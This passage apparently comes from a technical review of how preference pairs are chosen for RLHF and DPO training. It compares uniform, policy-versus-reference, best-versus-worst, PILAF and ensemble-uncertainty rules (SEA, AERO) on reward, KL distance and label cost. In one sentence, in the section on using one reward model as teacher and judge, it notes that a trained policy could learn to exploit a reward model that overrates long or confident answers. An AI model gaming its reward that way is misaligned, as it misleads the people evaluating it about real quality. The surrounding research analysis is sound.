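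The difference was smaller on real data. Zhao and Jun tested the greedy algorithm on human comparisons from the dataset of Bai and colleagues, training only a linear layer on a frozen Gemma model. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the pairs it selected predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained on pairs selected at random, by D-optimality or by three other methods. D-optimality did well early but then improved slowly, whereas choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the greedy algorithm's picks higher on average, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

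In a synthetic test of a simplified version of the second algorithm, choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps did far worse than every other method. The 40 closest pairs all differed in much the same way, so labeling them gave little information about the other 60.

Identifying the winner of every pair may be the wrong goal for training a policy. If a learner repeats one comparison until the estimated gap is two standard errors from zero, it needs about 10 labels for a gap of 2 and about 1,600 for a gap of 0.1. Most labels therefore go to the pair where choosing the wrong response lowers reward by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should also rank the responses below the best one correctly, and that a measure based only on the top choice would miss errors in that ranking.

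Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the final policy. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) do evaluate the final policy in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*. Their method learns which of several language models to use for each prompt, and they measure how much worse its recommendation is than the best available model. On three benchmarks, it needed fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. However, choosing from a fixed list of models is much simpler than training one to write better answers.

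### Precise rewards and better policies

Fisher information measures how precisely the labels determine the reward, not how much a policy improves when it trains on the pair. Feng and colleagues connect the two for their sampler, T-PILAF. Near the best policy, the matrix Σ/β describes how much a parameter error in each direction hurts performance. The remaining error has a covariance of at most a constant times Σ⁻¹/n. Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel, so the performance shortfall shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of parameters, whatever the true reward function is. Another sampling rule might estimate the reward precisely in directions that hardly affect the policy.

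This result describes the end of training with many labels. Earlier in training, the direct effect of each example also matters. If two excellent responses are tied, DPO lowers the probability of one of them whichever the annotator picks. A pair with an obvious winner provides little information, but it is safe to train on. In some training experiments, pairs with wide reward gaps produce better policies. Human annotators also find close pairs harder to judge.

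### Even votes on unequal responses

The formula also relies on the Bradley-Terry model, under which a vote near 50% means that the responses are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers annotators who miss part of the difference, for example because one answer contains a subtle error. In this model,

log-odds of choosing the first response = default tendency + attention · true reward gap.

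With no default tendency and an attention of 0.1, a true gap of 2 gives the better response only 55% of the votes. The label variance is close to its maximum, but each label provides only about a hundredth as much information about the true gap as a label on a tied pair at full attention. A rule that seeks out even votes could therefore spend many labels on differences that annotators can't see. More time or better tools for checking the answers would help more than another selection rule.

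If attention varies between pairs, there may be no single set of rewards that fits the votes. In Xing's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The best beats each of the other two 60% of the time, but the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time because the worst has an obvious flaw. If each pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit wrongly ranks the middle response first, with a reward of 1.11 compared with 0.98 for the best and 0 for the worst, even though the majority preferred the better response in every pair. If half of the comparisons are between the best and the middle response, and the other two pairs get a quarter each, the fit ranks the best first, with a reward of 1.09 compared with 1.00 for the middle.

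Pukdee and colleagues prove that training minimises the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. When no rewards fit every pair, the learned rewards fit the frequently compared pairs best. In their simulation, after 131,072 comparisons, predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the preferences did not fit Bradley-Terry and 2.8 points when they did.

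An uncertainty-maximising rule speeds up learning, but it can also change the reward model's final ranking because it shows annotators more of the contested pairs.

### How sampling changes the final policy

For DPO with unlimited labels, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the final policy is the same under every sampling distribution only if the preferences fit Bradley-Terry exactly. The proof assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution and that this distribution gives every response a nonzero probability.

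Identity preference optimisation makes the effect easier to see because its solution has an exact formula:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( win rate of y / β ).

The win rate of a response y is the average chance that y beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. In Xing's example, if all three responses are equally likely to be drawn, the win rate is 59% for the middle response and 57% for the best, because the middle one beats the worst so often. If the best and middle responses each make up 40% of the draws, the win rate is 56% for the best and 54% for the middle.

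No fixed sampling distribution works for every set of preferences. But if one response beats every other in a majority of votes, some sampling distribution always gives that response the largest increase over the reference policy. The distribution used in the proof samples preferred responses more often. This supports drawing pairs from a good current policy, although the analysis doesn't directly cover policy-versus-reference selection.

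### When the policy supplies the next pairs

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses two settings, λ and α, to model how each round of training affects the next. λ is the share of sampled responses that come from the latest policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. α is how closely the reference policy follows the latest policy, from 0, where the reference stays fixed, to 1, where training replaces it every round.

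Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time. The equal mixture of the three is then a natural resting point, but the policy moves away from it and keeps oscillating if

α² + 0.03 · (λ/β)² > 1.

With a fixed reference policy and β = 0.1, the left side is 3 if all responses come from the latest policy and 0.75 if half do. Mixing in responses from a fixed source can therefore prevent the oscillation. If λ is below about 0.38, the policy converges from any starting point. If training replaces the reference policy every round, the resting point is unstable for any positive λ.

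If the ranking is consistent and the reference policy follows the latest policy completely, each round adds to the top response's advantage, and that response eventually gets all the probability. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated if λ/β is large. Whether this is harmful depends on the task, since one answer may be enough for a factual question but not for a request for ideas.

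The paper tests these predictions on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of model responses. Each test uses four responses to a prompt, with each pairwise preference decided by a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness. This produced 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 with a strong consistent ranking. As predicted, raising α or λ/β made the oscillations larger in the cyclic sets and reduced the variety of responses in the others. The test applied the update formula directly to four probabilities instead of training a language model. The cycles also came partly from judging different pairs on different qualities. But people may also switch criteria between comparisons, and Xing finds cycles in human votes from the website Chatbot Arena that are too large to be sampling noise.

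## Training experiments with policy-versus-reference pairs

Three groups have compared training language models on policy-versus-reference pairs with training them on uniformly selected pairs. In most of these experiments, policy-versus-reference pairs led to lower reward. In the one study that also reports KL distance, they kept the policy closer to the reference.

### Four rules with the same annotator

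Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the preferred answers in Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF dataset and used the result as the reference policy. They then ran DPO training on the dataset's 161,000 prompts, with β = 0.1. The reward model Skywork-Reward-8B served as the annotator, comparing two responses at a time and returning only a preference. It also scored the trained policies on about 8,550 test prompts.

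The experiment compared four selection rules: uniform, best-versus-worst from eight candidates, policy-versus-reference, and PILAF. For half of its pairs, PILAF tilts the sampling of one response slightly towards the reference policy and the other slightly away from it. Best-versus-worst selection ranked its candidates by implicit reward, so every rule used one comparison per prompt.

Feng and colleagues tested the rules in an iterative and a fully online setup. The iterative runs shared the same first round, which used uniform selection, and differed only in the second. The fully online runs all started from the same policy.

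| Rule | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Fully online: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-versus-worst | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Policy-versus-reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL distance. For policy-versus-reference selection in the online set-up, the paper reports an objective of −8.96, but the value calculated from its reward and KL figures is −8.07. This selection rule ranks last with either value.

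Policy-versus-reference selection had the lowest reward in both set-ups. It ranked second on the objective in the iterative runs only because its policy stayed closest to the reference. If the objective subtracted less than about 0.04 per unit of KL distance, instead of 0.1, best-versus-worst selection would rank above it.

In the online runs, policy-versus-reference selection no longer made up for its low reward by staying close to the reference. Best-versus-worst selection and PILAF both achieved more reward at a smaller KL distance, so they would score higher at any value of β. Policy-versus-reference selection also earned 1.46 less reward than uniform selection. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size means the higher-reward response would be preferred 81% of the time.

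PILAF had the highest reward and objective in both set-ups. In the online set-up, its reward was only 0.08 higher than uniform selection's, and most of its advantage on the objective came from a KL distance that was about six units smaller.

Rewards differed more between set-ups than between rules. PILAF's reward was 4.9 higher in the online runs than in the iterative ones, while the largest difference between rules within one set-up was 1.5. Fresh responses are a likely reason, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, but the online runs also sampled at a higher temperature (1.0 instead of 0.7).

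Feng and colleagues repeated the online experiment from a policy that had overfitted a fixed set of older comparisons. PILAF again had the best objective, at −6.19, followed by best-versus-worst selection at −7.28, policy-versus-reference at −7.82 and uniform selection at −7.93. Policy-versus-reference selection again had the lowest reward, at −6.00 compared with −3.95 for uniform selection, but its KL distance was less than half that of uniform selection. It had the worst objective in the ordinary online runs but not in these, so its ranking depends partly on where training started.

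### Possible reasons for the low reward

The policy-versus-reference runs also used a different loss. Feng and colleagues took the pairing rule from XPO, a method by Xie and colleagues, and added its exploration bonus to the loss, which lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. No run used these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the bonus.

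The bonus was probably too small to matter much, though, because its weight α was only 0.000005. When two responses have equal implicit rewards, the DPO loss pushes down the log-probability of the losing response with a weight of β/2, or 0.05, which is ten thousand times as large. The bonus would match the DPO term only if the winner's implicit reward were already about 10 higher than the loser's. This assumes the implementation scaled the two terms as the XPO formula does.

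Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, blame the pairs. Once the current policy beats the reference policy almost every time, the labels provide little information about which of the current policy's responses is best. The same problem arises in the theoretical counterexample to XPO's pairs.

This could also explain why the rule did worse in Feng and colleagues' online runs. In the iterative set-up, the second-round pairs all came from a policy with only one round of training. In the online set-up, the policy kept improving while the reference stayed the same, so the comparisons became more lopsided.

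Chen and colleagues tested their explanation with the ordinary DPO loss, which leaves the bonus out of the comparison. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the annotator. One run drew both responses from the latest policy, and the other drew one of them from the initial policy. After two rounds, the first run's model beat the initial policy in 86.95% of comparisons, and the second run's model did so in 86.83%. After three rounds, the figures were 91.24% and 89.44%.

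The rewards differ more. After two rounds, the average reward was −3.35 when both responses came from the latest policy and −4.09 when one came from the initial policy. After three rounds, the averages were probably −0.02 and −2.63. The paper's table lists these two averages the other way round, but its main results list −0.02 for ordinary DPO, and according to its text, the rewards under policy-versus-reference selection changed little in the third round.

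A win rate hides much of this difference because it doesn't measure how much better the winning response is. A policy that already beats its opponent 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, however much its responses improve.

Chen and colleagues measured only reward and win rate in this comparison, so the policy with the lower reward may also have stayed closer to the reference. With β = 0.1, it would have to be about 26 units closer in KL distance to make up for a reward 2.61 lower. The largest such gap between these two rules in Feng and colleagues' three experiments was about 22.

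SE-POPO compares the current policy with a fixed opponent, but periodically replaces that opponent with a newly trained policy. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for ordinary DPO. SE-POPO also adds an exploration bonus, so this small gain can't be attributed to the updated opponent alone.

Xie and colleagues' theory uses policy-versus-reference pairs, but in their experiments they drew both responses from the current policy and changed only the loss, so the results do not test the pair rule. After three rounds, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, compared with 27.3% and 24.9% for ordinary DPO. Xie and colleagues warn that different random seeds can shift such win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gain.

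### Three rounds on two datasets

Shi and colleagues compared four sources of pairs over three rounds of DPO, repeating each run with three random seeds. The table gives the final win rates on test prompts from two datasets, Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt.

| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy only | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy only (uniform selection) | 78.3% | 83.5% |
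| Policy-versus-reference | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Policy-versus-reference selection was 0.4 points ahead of uniform selection on Safe-RLHF and 1.4 points behind on Iterative-Prompt. There were only three seeds and the error ranges overlap, so these results don't establish that either method is better.

The paper's headline gain of 7.4% on Safe-RLHF is the mixed sampler's improvement over using pairs from the reference policy only. Shi and colleagues call that baseline "vanilla DPO", whereas Feng and colleagues use "vanilla" for pairs from the current policy. Switching from the reference policy to uniform selection from the current policy gains 5.0 of the 7.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 4.5 of the 5.4 points on Iterative-Prompt. The mixed sampler's advantage over uniform selection is therefore 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt.

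The mixed sampler also differed slightly from the one in the convergence theorem, which needs both ordinary and tilted pairs. Tilted pairs made up 70% of the mixture on Safe-RLHF and all of it on Iterative-Prompt. Uniform selection has no such share to set, and adjusting it for each dataset could account for part of a small lead.

Even so, the mixed sampler came first on both datasets, and PILAF, which uses nearly the same construction, came first in all three of Feng and colleagues' experiments. Both rules stay closer to the current policy than policy-versus-reference selection, which did worse in all five cases. This fits the idea that some contrast helps but that comparing against an outdated reference model creates too much.

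Neither study varied only the distance, which would be the direct test. They also don't show which of the two samplers is better. Feng and colleagues left the mixed sampler out of their comparison because it has more settings to tune.

### What each pair costs

Feng and colleagues measure how much generation and annotation each pair requires. They measure generation in responses written by one model, and count a tilted response twice because it takes two models to write. They measure annotation in responses the annotator has to read. The table applies the same method to the mixed sampler, using its share of tilted pairs on each dataset.

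| Rule | Generation | Responses read by the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 2 |
| Policy-versus-reference | 2 | 2 |
| PILAF | 3 on average | 2 |
| Mixed sampler, 70% tilted | 3.4 on average | 2 |
| Mixed sampler, all tilted | 4 | 2 |
| Best-versus-worst of 8, ranked by implicit reward | 8 | 2 |
| Best-versus-worst of 8, ranked by the annotator | 8 | 8 |

The mixed sampler requires up to twice as much generation as uniform selection, while PILAF requires 1.5 times as much. Policy-versus-reference selection requires no more generation than uniform selection, so it would be attractive if it performed equally well.

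The last two rows are easy to confuse because, in published experiments on best-versus-worst selection, the annotator often scores every candidate. In one experiment in *BEACON* (2025), a Skywork reward model scores all sixteen responses to a prompt, and DPO trains on the highest and lowest, so each training pair uses sixteen judgements. The extra judgements take little compute with a reward model, but people would have to read and rate all sixteen responses. If they could only compare two at a time, finding the best and worst of eight would take ten comparisons, even if they never made a mistake.

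*BEACON* also tests a way to generate fewer candidates. The method starts with three responses and adds more one at a time, up to sixteen, as long as another is likely to be worth the extra computation. The average number generated tends to fall in later training rounds.

Generating more candidate responses does not guarantee a better policy. Xie and colleagues compared their runs with an existing model trained on the best and worst of eight responses, four times as many as ordinary DPO uses. That model scored higher than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7% versus 27.3%) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1% versus 24.9%).

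Whether PILAF's extra generation is worthwhile depends on how many labels it saves. In the iterative set-up, it reached the other rules' final rewards around halfway through training, and Feng and colleagues put the saving at about 40% of training time. They count this as a saving in annotation too, but the annotator labels all the pairs in a round before the model trains on them. The paper's training settings also list two epochs, or passes through the data. If both passes belong to the same round, a run that stops after 60% of its steps has already used every label at least once. A clearer test would give PILAF fewer labelled pairs from the start.

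If PILAF really did need 40% fewer labels, it would also generate slightly fewer responses in total, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for every 2 that uniform selection generates. By the same calculation, best-versus-worst selection from eight responses would have to save 75% of labels to generate as few responses as uniform selection.

In the fully online set-up, each step uses new labels, so runs with the same number of steps use the same number of labels. PILAF's higher objective there is better evidence that it uses labels efficiently, but the final results alone don't show how many more labels uniform selection would need to match PILAF, or whether it ever would.

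### One reward model as teacher and judge

Feng and colleagues used the Skywork reward model both to supply the labels and to grade the result. This suits the narrow question of which selection rule lets a model learn a given annotator's preferences fastest. Chen and colleagues defend the practice, arguing that in real use the model should satisfy the people whose preferences guide its training. They consider benchmarks with a different judge a poor guide to how well an RLHF method works.

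The argument is weaker when a reward model stands in for human annotators. If the reward model overrates long or confident answers, a rule that teaches the policy to exploit this will look efficient, even though people might not prefer the result. A large KL distance is some warning of this, but a useful change can produce an equally large distance.

Skywork-Reward-8B is also fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, the same model the policy started from. Its preferences may therefore be easier for the policy to learn than human preferences.

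When two methods score close together, their ranking can depend on the evaluation. In Chen and colleagues' main results, XPO beat ordinary DPO after three rounds according to the reward model that had supplied the labels. XPO also led 38.2% to 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, but it trailed 8.21 to 8.28 on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of ten.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with XPO for three rounds, generating eight responses from the current policy and eight from the reference policy for each prompt. A Skywork reward model supplied the preferences, and GPT models graded the final policy. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.8% to 47.1% with one judge and from 28.6% to 40.8% with another. Training that includes reference responses can therefore improve win rates under judges that didn't supply the training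 preferences. But the paper did not include a run with the same loss and only current-policy responses, so the gains can't be attributed to the choice of pairs.

The results may also depend on the starting model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues) reports that responses from the current policy are not always the best training data for DPO. A model that starts out weak might benefit from reference responses for longer than the models tested here, and Feng and colleagues used only one model size. They also give a single figure for each rule, with no spread across random seeds. PILAF won in all three experiments, which makes pure luck less likely, but the experiments share the same prompts, reference policy and annotator, so they are not independent tests.

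## Training experiments with uncertainty-maximising pairs

The largest reported reductions in labels come from systems that choose pairs by how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees about them. The best-known result is a tenfold reduction compared with offline RLHF, but much of it may come from fresh responses and a more stable training algorithm. Comparisons with a passive online learner better isolate the effect of choosing pairs, and they show smaller reductions.

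### A fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 in a simple setting with a fixed language model. The model generated candidate responses, a simulated annotator compared two of them, and the reward model learned from the annotator's choices. To answer a test prompt, the system drew many responses from the language model and returned the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling.

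Double Thompson sampling, which compares the responses that two randomly chosen reward models from an ensemble score highest, needed fewer labels than random pairs to reach the same performance. It also beat maximum variance and Boltzmann exploration. Boltzmann exploration favours high-scoring responses too but uses a single reward model, so the ensemble seems to have helped in some way beyond favouring good responses. Asghari and colleagues say that this and related work reported two- to fivefold reductions in labels.

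Keeping the language model fixed makes the selection rules easier to compare, because every rule chooses from the same supply of responses. But it also limits how much the system can improve. For example, picking the best of a hundred responses moves the output a KL distance of at most 3.6 from the original model, whereas the trained policies in Feng and colleagues' experiments moved between 12 and 35. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) included a similar system with a fixed language model in its comparison. That system stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the language model produced no better responses to choose from.

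### Training the language model as well

Three of the four authors of the 2024 study were also among the authors of *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which trains the language model throughout. It compares four versions of RLHF:

- offline RLHF, where all pairs come from the starting model
- periodic RLHF, which refreshes the responses every 400 batches
- online RLHF, which updates both models after every batch and labels a random two of sixteen candidates
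- the same online method with maximum-variance pairs, chosen by a hundred-member ensemble.

The 200,000 training prompts cover writing, coding, mathematics, science and other common uses. For evaluation, the trained model and the starting model each answer 1,000 new prompts. The simulated annotator gives the probability that a person would prefer the trained model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

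The last version used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. It also generated fewer responses. The online method generates sixteen responses for each labelled prompt and sixteen more for a second, unlabelled prompt, or 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. Offline RLHF generates two responses per prompt for labelling and two more for training the policy, or 800,000 in total. The methods also use different amounts of compute for scoring and training, so these totals do not show which needs less compute overall.

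### How much of the gain comes from the pairs

The tenfold saving combines several changes. Both online versions use fresh responses, and both add what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge to the policy update. For a response y compared with y′, the update changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

p − ½ + ε,

where p is the reward model's probability that y would win and ε is the nudge, a small positive number. The algorithm applies the update to each pair in both orders. Without the nudge, a pair with p = 0.7 gives the better response a weight of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. If ε is 0.02, the weights become +0.22 and −0.18, so the pair as a whole pushes probability up slightly.

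Without this nudge, the online runs improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge. The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of a poor response doesn't determine where that probability goes, so some of it can move to even worse responses.

Only the difference between the two online versions measures the effect of pair selection. The version with maximum-variance pairs has the highest win rate in the paper's plot, but the paper doesn't quantify its lead over random pairs. Pair selection could therefore account for a small or a large part of the tenfold saving. For example, if random pairs needed 40,000 labels to reach the same win rate, selection would contribute a factor of two and the other changes a factor of five.

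The comparison between these two versions has few other confounds. The maximum-variance version's main reward model has a slightly more complex output layer, but Asghari and colleagues found that this layer did not help the other versions. The ensemble heads train on features from the main network without changing that network, so they can make the main reward model more accurate only by choosing better pairs.

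Selection can also affect the policy directly. For each label, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on three pairs of high- and low-scoring candidates chosen by the reward model. Even for the labelled pair, the policy follows the reward model's probability rather than the annotator's choice. If the reward model gives two excellent responses equal scores, the weights are close to zero apart from the nudge, so the policy does not have to lower the probability of one of them, as it would in DPO. Close, informative pairs are therefore safer here than in ordinary DPO.

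The paper compares the four versions on win rate alone. Its policy update penalises distance from a moving average of the policy's own recent weights, so nothing keeps the policy near the starting model. Some of the difference in win rate could therefore reflect how far each policy moved from that model. The simulated annotator also judges the final models, though its noisy choices make the experiment a more realistic test of the maximum-variance rule.

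### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion. They fit each method's win rate with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the trained model draws level with the starting model, and b determines how quickly it improves after that. The share of comparisons that the trained model loses, 1 − w, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of labels doubles. With b = 0.25, halving that share takes sixteen times as many labels. With b = 0.5, it takes four times as many.

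Because of this, a method with a larger b gains an ever-growing advantage. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that match n online labels:

n_offline = a_offline · (n / a_online)^(b_online / b_offline).

The two reported points, 20,000 labels matching 200,000 and one million matching one billion, imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the online method. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. With the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give about a 230-fold gain at one million labels, and a ratio of 2.4 would give about a 2,400-fold gain.

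The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels used in the experiment, and one million online labels is five times the number of training prompts. At that distance, the shape of the curve matters as much as its constants. The formula assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%, but a model with nine billion parameters may level off earlier. If offline RLHF levelled off below the online method's win rate, no number of offline labels would match it. If the online method levelled off first, the gain would be smaller than projected.

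The thousandfold figure also compares the complete method with offline RLHF. The paper gives no such projection comparing maximum-variance pairs with random pairs in the online setting, which is the comparison that matters for choosing a selection rule.

### Thompson sampling against a passive online learner

Liu and colleagues made that kind of comparison with their system, SEA. They started from Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that could already summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A Skywork reward model acted as the annotator and always chose the response it scored higher. The passive baseline was online DPO, which compared two fresh responses from the current policy for each prompt.

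SEA picks the first response by Thompson sampling and the second by ensemble variance, which is nearly the same rule that Singhal and colleagues later used. The ensemble is a set of small heads on a frozen pretrained network, and it keeps learning from all the labels collected so far.

SEA reached the same win rates as the passive learner with between a fifth and a half of the labels. It beat the passive learner at all three model sizes. It also did so when the DPO loss was replaced with identity preference optimisation or with SLiC, which stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough. The improvement was largest with DPO.

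The researchers also retrained XPO and APL with DPO in the same fully online set-up. XPO finished slightly ahead of the passive learner at one billion parameters but behind it at the larger sizes. APL learned much faster than the passive learner at one billion parameters but had almost no advantage at 6.9 billion.

SEA needs fewer annotator labels partly because its ensemble labels some of the training pairs itself. When Singhal and colleagues ran SEA with its recommended settings, the ensemble supplied 29% of the training labels. If these labels were as useful as the annotator's, they would reduce the number of annotator labels needed by 29% without any improvement in the choice of pairs.

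Liu and colleagues used the one-billion-parameter model to separate the effect of pair selection from the effect of training on the ensemble's labels. One version used the ensemble to select pairs but trained the policy only on the annotator's labels. It did better than passive online DPO, and adding the ensemble's labels improved it further. The order was the same when they used best-of-N sampling to produce the final answers. This is some of the clearest evidence that uncertainty-based selection helps by itself, though it covers only one model size and one task. The reported saving of two to five times applies to the full system.

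They also replaced the Skywork annotator with GPT-4o-mini, whose choices were less consistent. SEA still learned fastest and finished best. The other two active methods swapped places. XPO now finished ahead of the passive learner, while APL started quickly but fell behind it. SEA's advantage therefore depended less on the annotator than that of the other two methods.

### Good answers during training or a good final model

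Liu and colleagues compared three ways of using the ensemble: double Thompson sampling, SEA's mixed rule, and a rule that picks the pair whose reward gap varies most across the ensemble. They measured the quality of the responses shown to the annotator during training and of the resulting model.

Double Thompson sampling showed the annotator the best responses, because it is designed to pick two good ones, and the pure uncertainty rule showed the worst. However, SEA's rule produced the best model, followed by pure uncertainty and then double Thompson sampling.

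This partly reverses the result of Dwaracherla and colleagues, in which double Thompson sampling beat maximum variance. The training methods may explain the difference. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a fixed language model with best-of-N sampling, so the reward model mainly had to distinguish between the best candidates, and double Thompson sampling concentrates labels on those. Liu and colleagues also trained the policy on the selected pairs with DPO. They suggest that two responses of similar quality produce weaker training updates and less varied information.

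The choice also depends on who gives the feedback. A chatbot that occasionally asks its users to compare two answers should avoid showing them bad ones, so double Thompson sampling suits it. Showing poor responses to paid annotators doesn't harm the product, so only the label's usefulness for training matters, and SEA's rule is the better choice on this evidence.

### Paying for labels only where the ensemble disagrees

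Singhal and colleagues keep SEA's general approach in AERO but request a label only when the ensemble's votes for the best response are widely spread. The ensemble labels the remaining prompts.

Otsu's method sets the disagreement threshold separately for each batch of 128 prompts, choosing the split that best separates high-disagreement prompts from low-disagreement ones. The number of paid labels can therefore vary during training. For the first eight batches, every prompt goes to the annotator because the untrained ensemble's votes are not yet informative.

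The comparison includes passive online DPO, SEA and an adapted version of COPO, which adds an exploration bonus for unfamiliar responses. All the methods used UltraFeedback prompts and a Skywork reward model as the annotator. The table gives the number of labels each method requested from the annotator and its final score on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Method | Llama 1B: labels | Score | Qwen 1.5B: labels | Score | Llama 8B: labels | Score |
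|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 8.1% | 0 | 10.1% | 0 | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 64,000 | 8.8% | 64,000 | 12.9% | 38,400 | 40.5% |
| COPO | 64,000 | 11.1% | 64,000 | 12.5% | 38,400 | 38.9% |
| SEA | 45,300 | 11.5% | 45,300 | 14.2% | 27,300 | 44.4% |
| AERO | 27,300 | 11.7% | 31,500 | 15.3% | 18,300 | 44.4% |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and scored at least as well. On the smaller Llama model, the scores of AERO, SEA and COPO are too close to rank, since each has a standard error of about half a point. The online DPO scores and all the 8B scores come from single runs.

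The table also includes a test of SEA by a different group, using different models and prompts. SEA scored higher than online DPO on all three models with about 29% fewer labels. As in the original experiments, this result includes the benefit of the ensemble's own labels.

AERO's results were less favourable on Arena-Hard, another benchmark. With adjustments for length and formatting, the 8B starting model scored 17.0%, compared with 17.2% after AERO training, 17.7% after online DPO and 15.8% after SEA. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this test doesn't show that AERO improved the model.

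### Which part of AERO saves labels

To test AERO's routing, Singhal and colleagues sent the annotator the same proportion of prompts as AERO does, but chose them at random. Over three paired runs, AERO had the higher average win rate at every number of labels. The filter for ambiguous pairs mattered much less. After an initial spike, it dropped only five to ten examples per batch, and it reduced the total number of training pairs by about 5.5%.

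None of the experiments in the AERO paper replaces AERO's pairs with random ones. AERO and SEA choose pairs for paid labels in nearly the same way, so AERO's advantage over SEA comes mainly from how it chooses prompts and from its use of the ensemble's labels.

Another test suggests that extra labels from the annotator soon added little. The researchers fixed the share of prompts that went to the annotator, always taking those with the most disagreement. With a share of 15%, the smaller Llama model used 10,400 labels and reached a win rate of 66.2% against its starting point. With 65%, it used almost four times as many labels (39,800) and reached 66.8%. AERO's automatic threshold used about 27,000 labels and reached 63.8% to 64.6%. The fixed shares had only one run each, so their order means little.

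The ensemble's labels were useful even though they agreed with the annotator on only 76.4% of 6,381 pairs in a separate check. The errors affected only the policy, because the ensemble was trained only on the annotator's labels. Training it on its own labels could have reinforced its mistakes.

AERO needs fewer labels but more computation. Over three runs with the smaller Llama model, it used about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 labels, compared with 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels for online DPO. It also generated ten times as many responses. Each additional GPU-hour saved about 1,200 labels, which would be worth about $12 at one cent per label. The extra computation is worthwhile if people supply the labels, but it may not be if a cheap reward model does.

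The annotator in these experiments also judged the main win rates, a problem that AlpacaEval avoids by using another judge.

### Using reward scores in place of uncertainty

Some methods described as uncertainty-based use no uncertainty estimate in their experiments. One example is the method in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly meant to avoid refitting the reward model to all past labels whenever a new one arrives. It updates the reward model using the newest label and a running matrix that summarises how much information earlier labels provided, so the computation per label stays constant as the data grow.

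In the theoretical version, the learner uses this matrix to pick the most uncertain prompt and pair of responses, as in Das and colleagues' APO. Its shortfall shrinks at the same rate as APO's as the number of labels grows. The matrix takes too much computation to use with a large language model, so the practical version instead ranks the responses by predicted reward and compares the best with the worst.

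The researchers tested it by training reward models on 6,400 selected examples from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often the resulting models predicted preferences correctly on held-out data.

| Base model and update method | Random selection | Highest-versus-lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, standard fit | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| Llama 8B, one-pass | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 7B, standard fit | 67.4% | 67.3% |
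| Qwen 7B, one-pass | 66.8% | 67.1% |

The reported error ranges are ±0.3 to ±0.6 points, so only the second row shows a clear advantage for the selection rule. The one-pass update reduced training time by about 70%, whether pairs were chosen by the rule or at random. These results support the update method much more than the selection rule.

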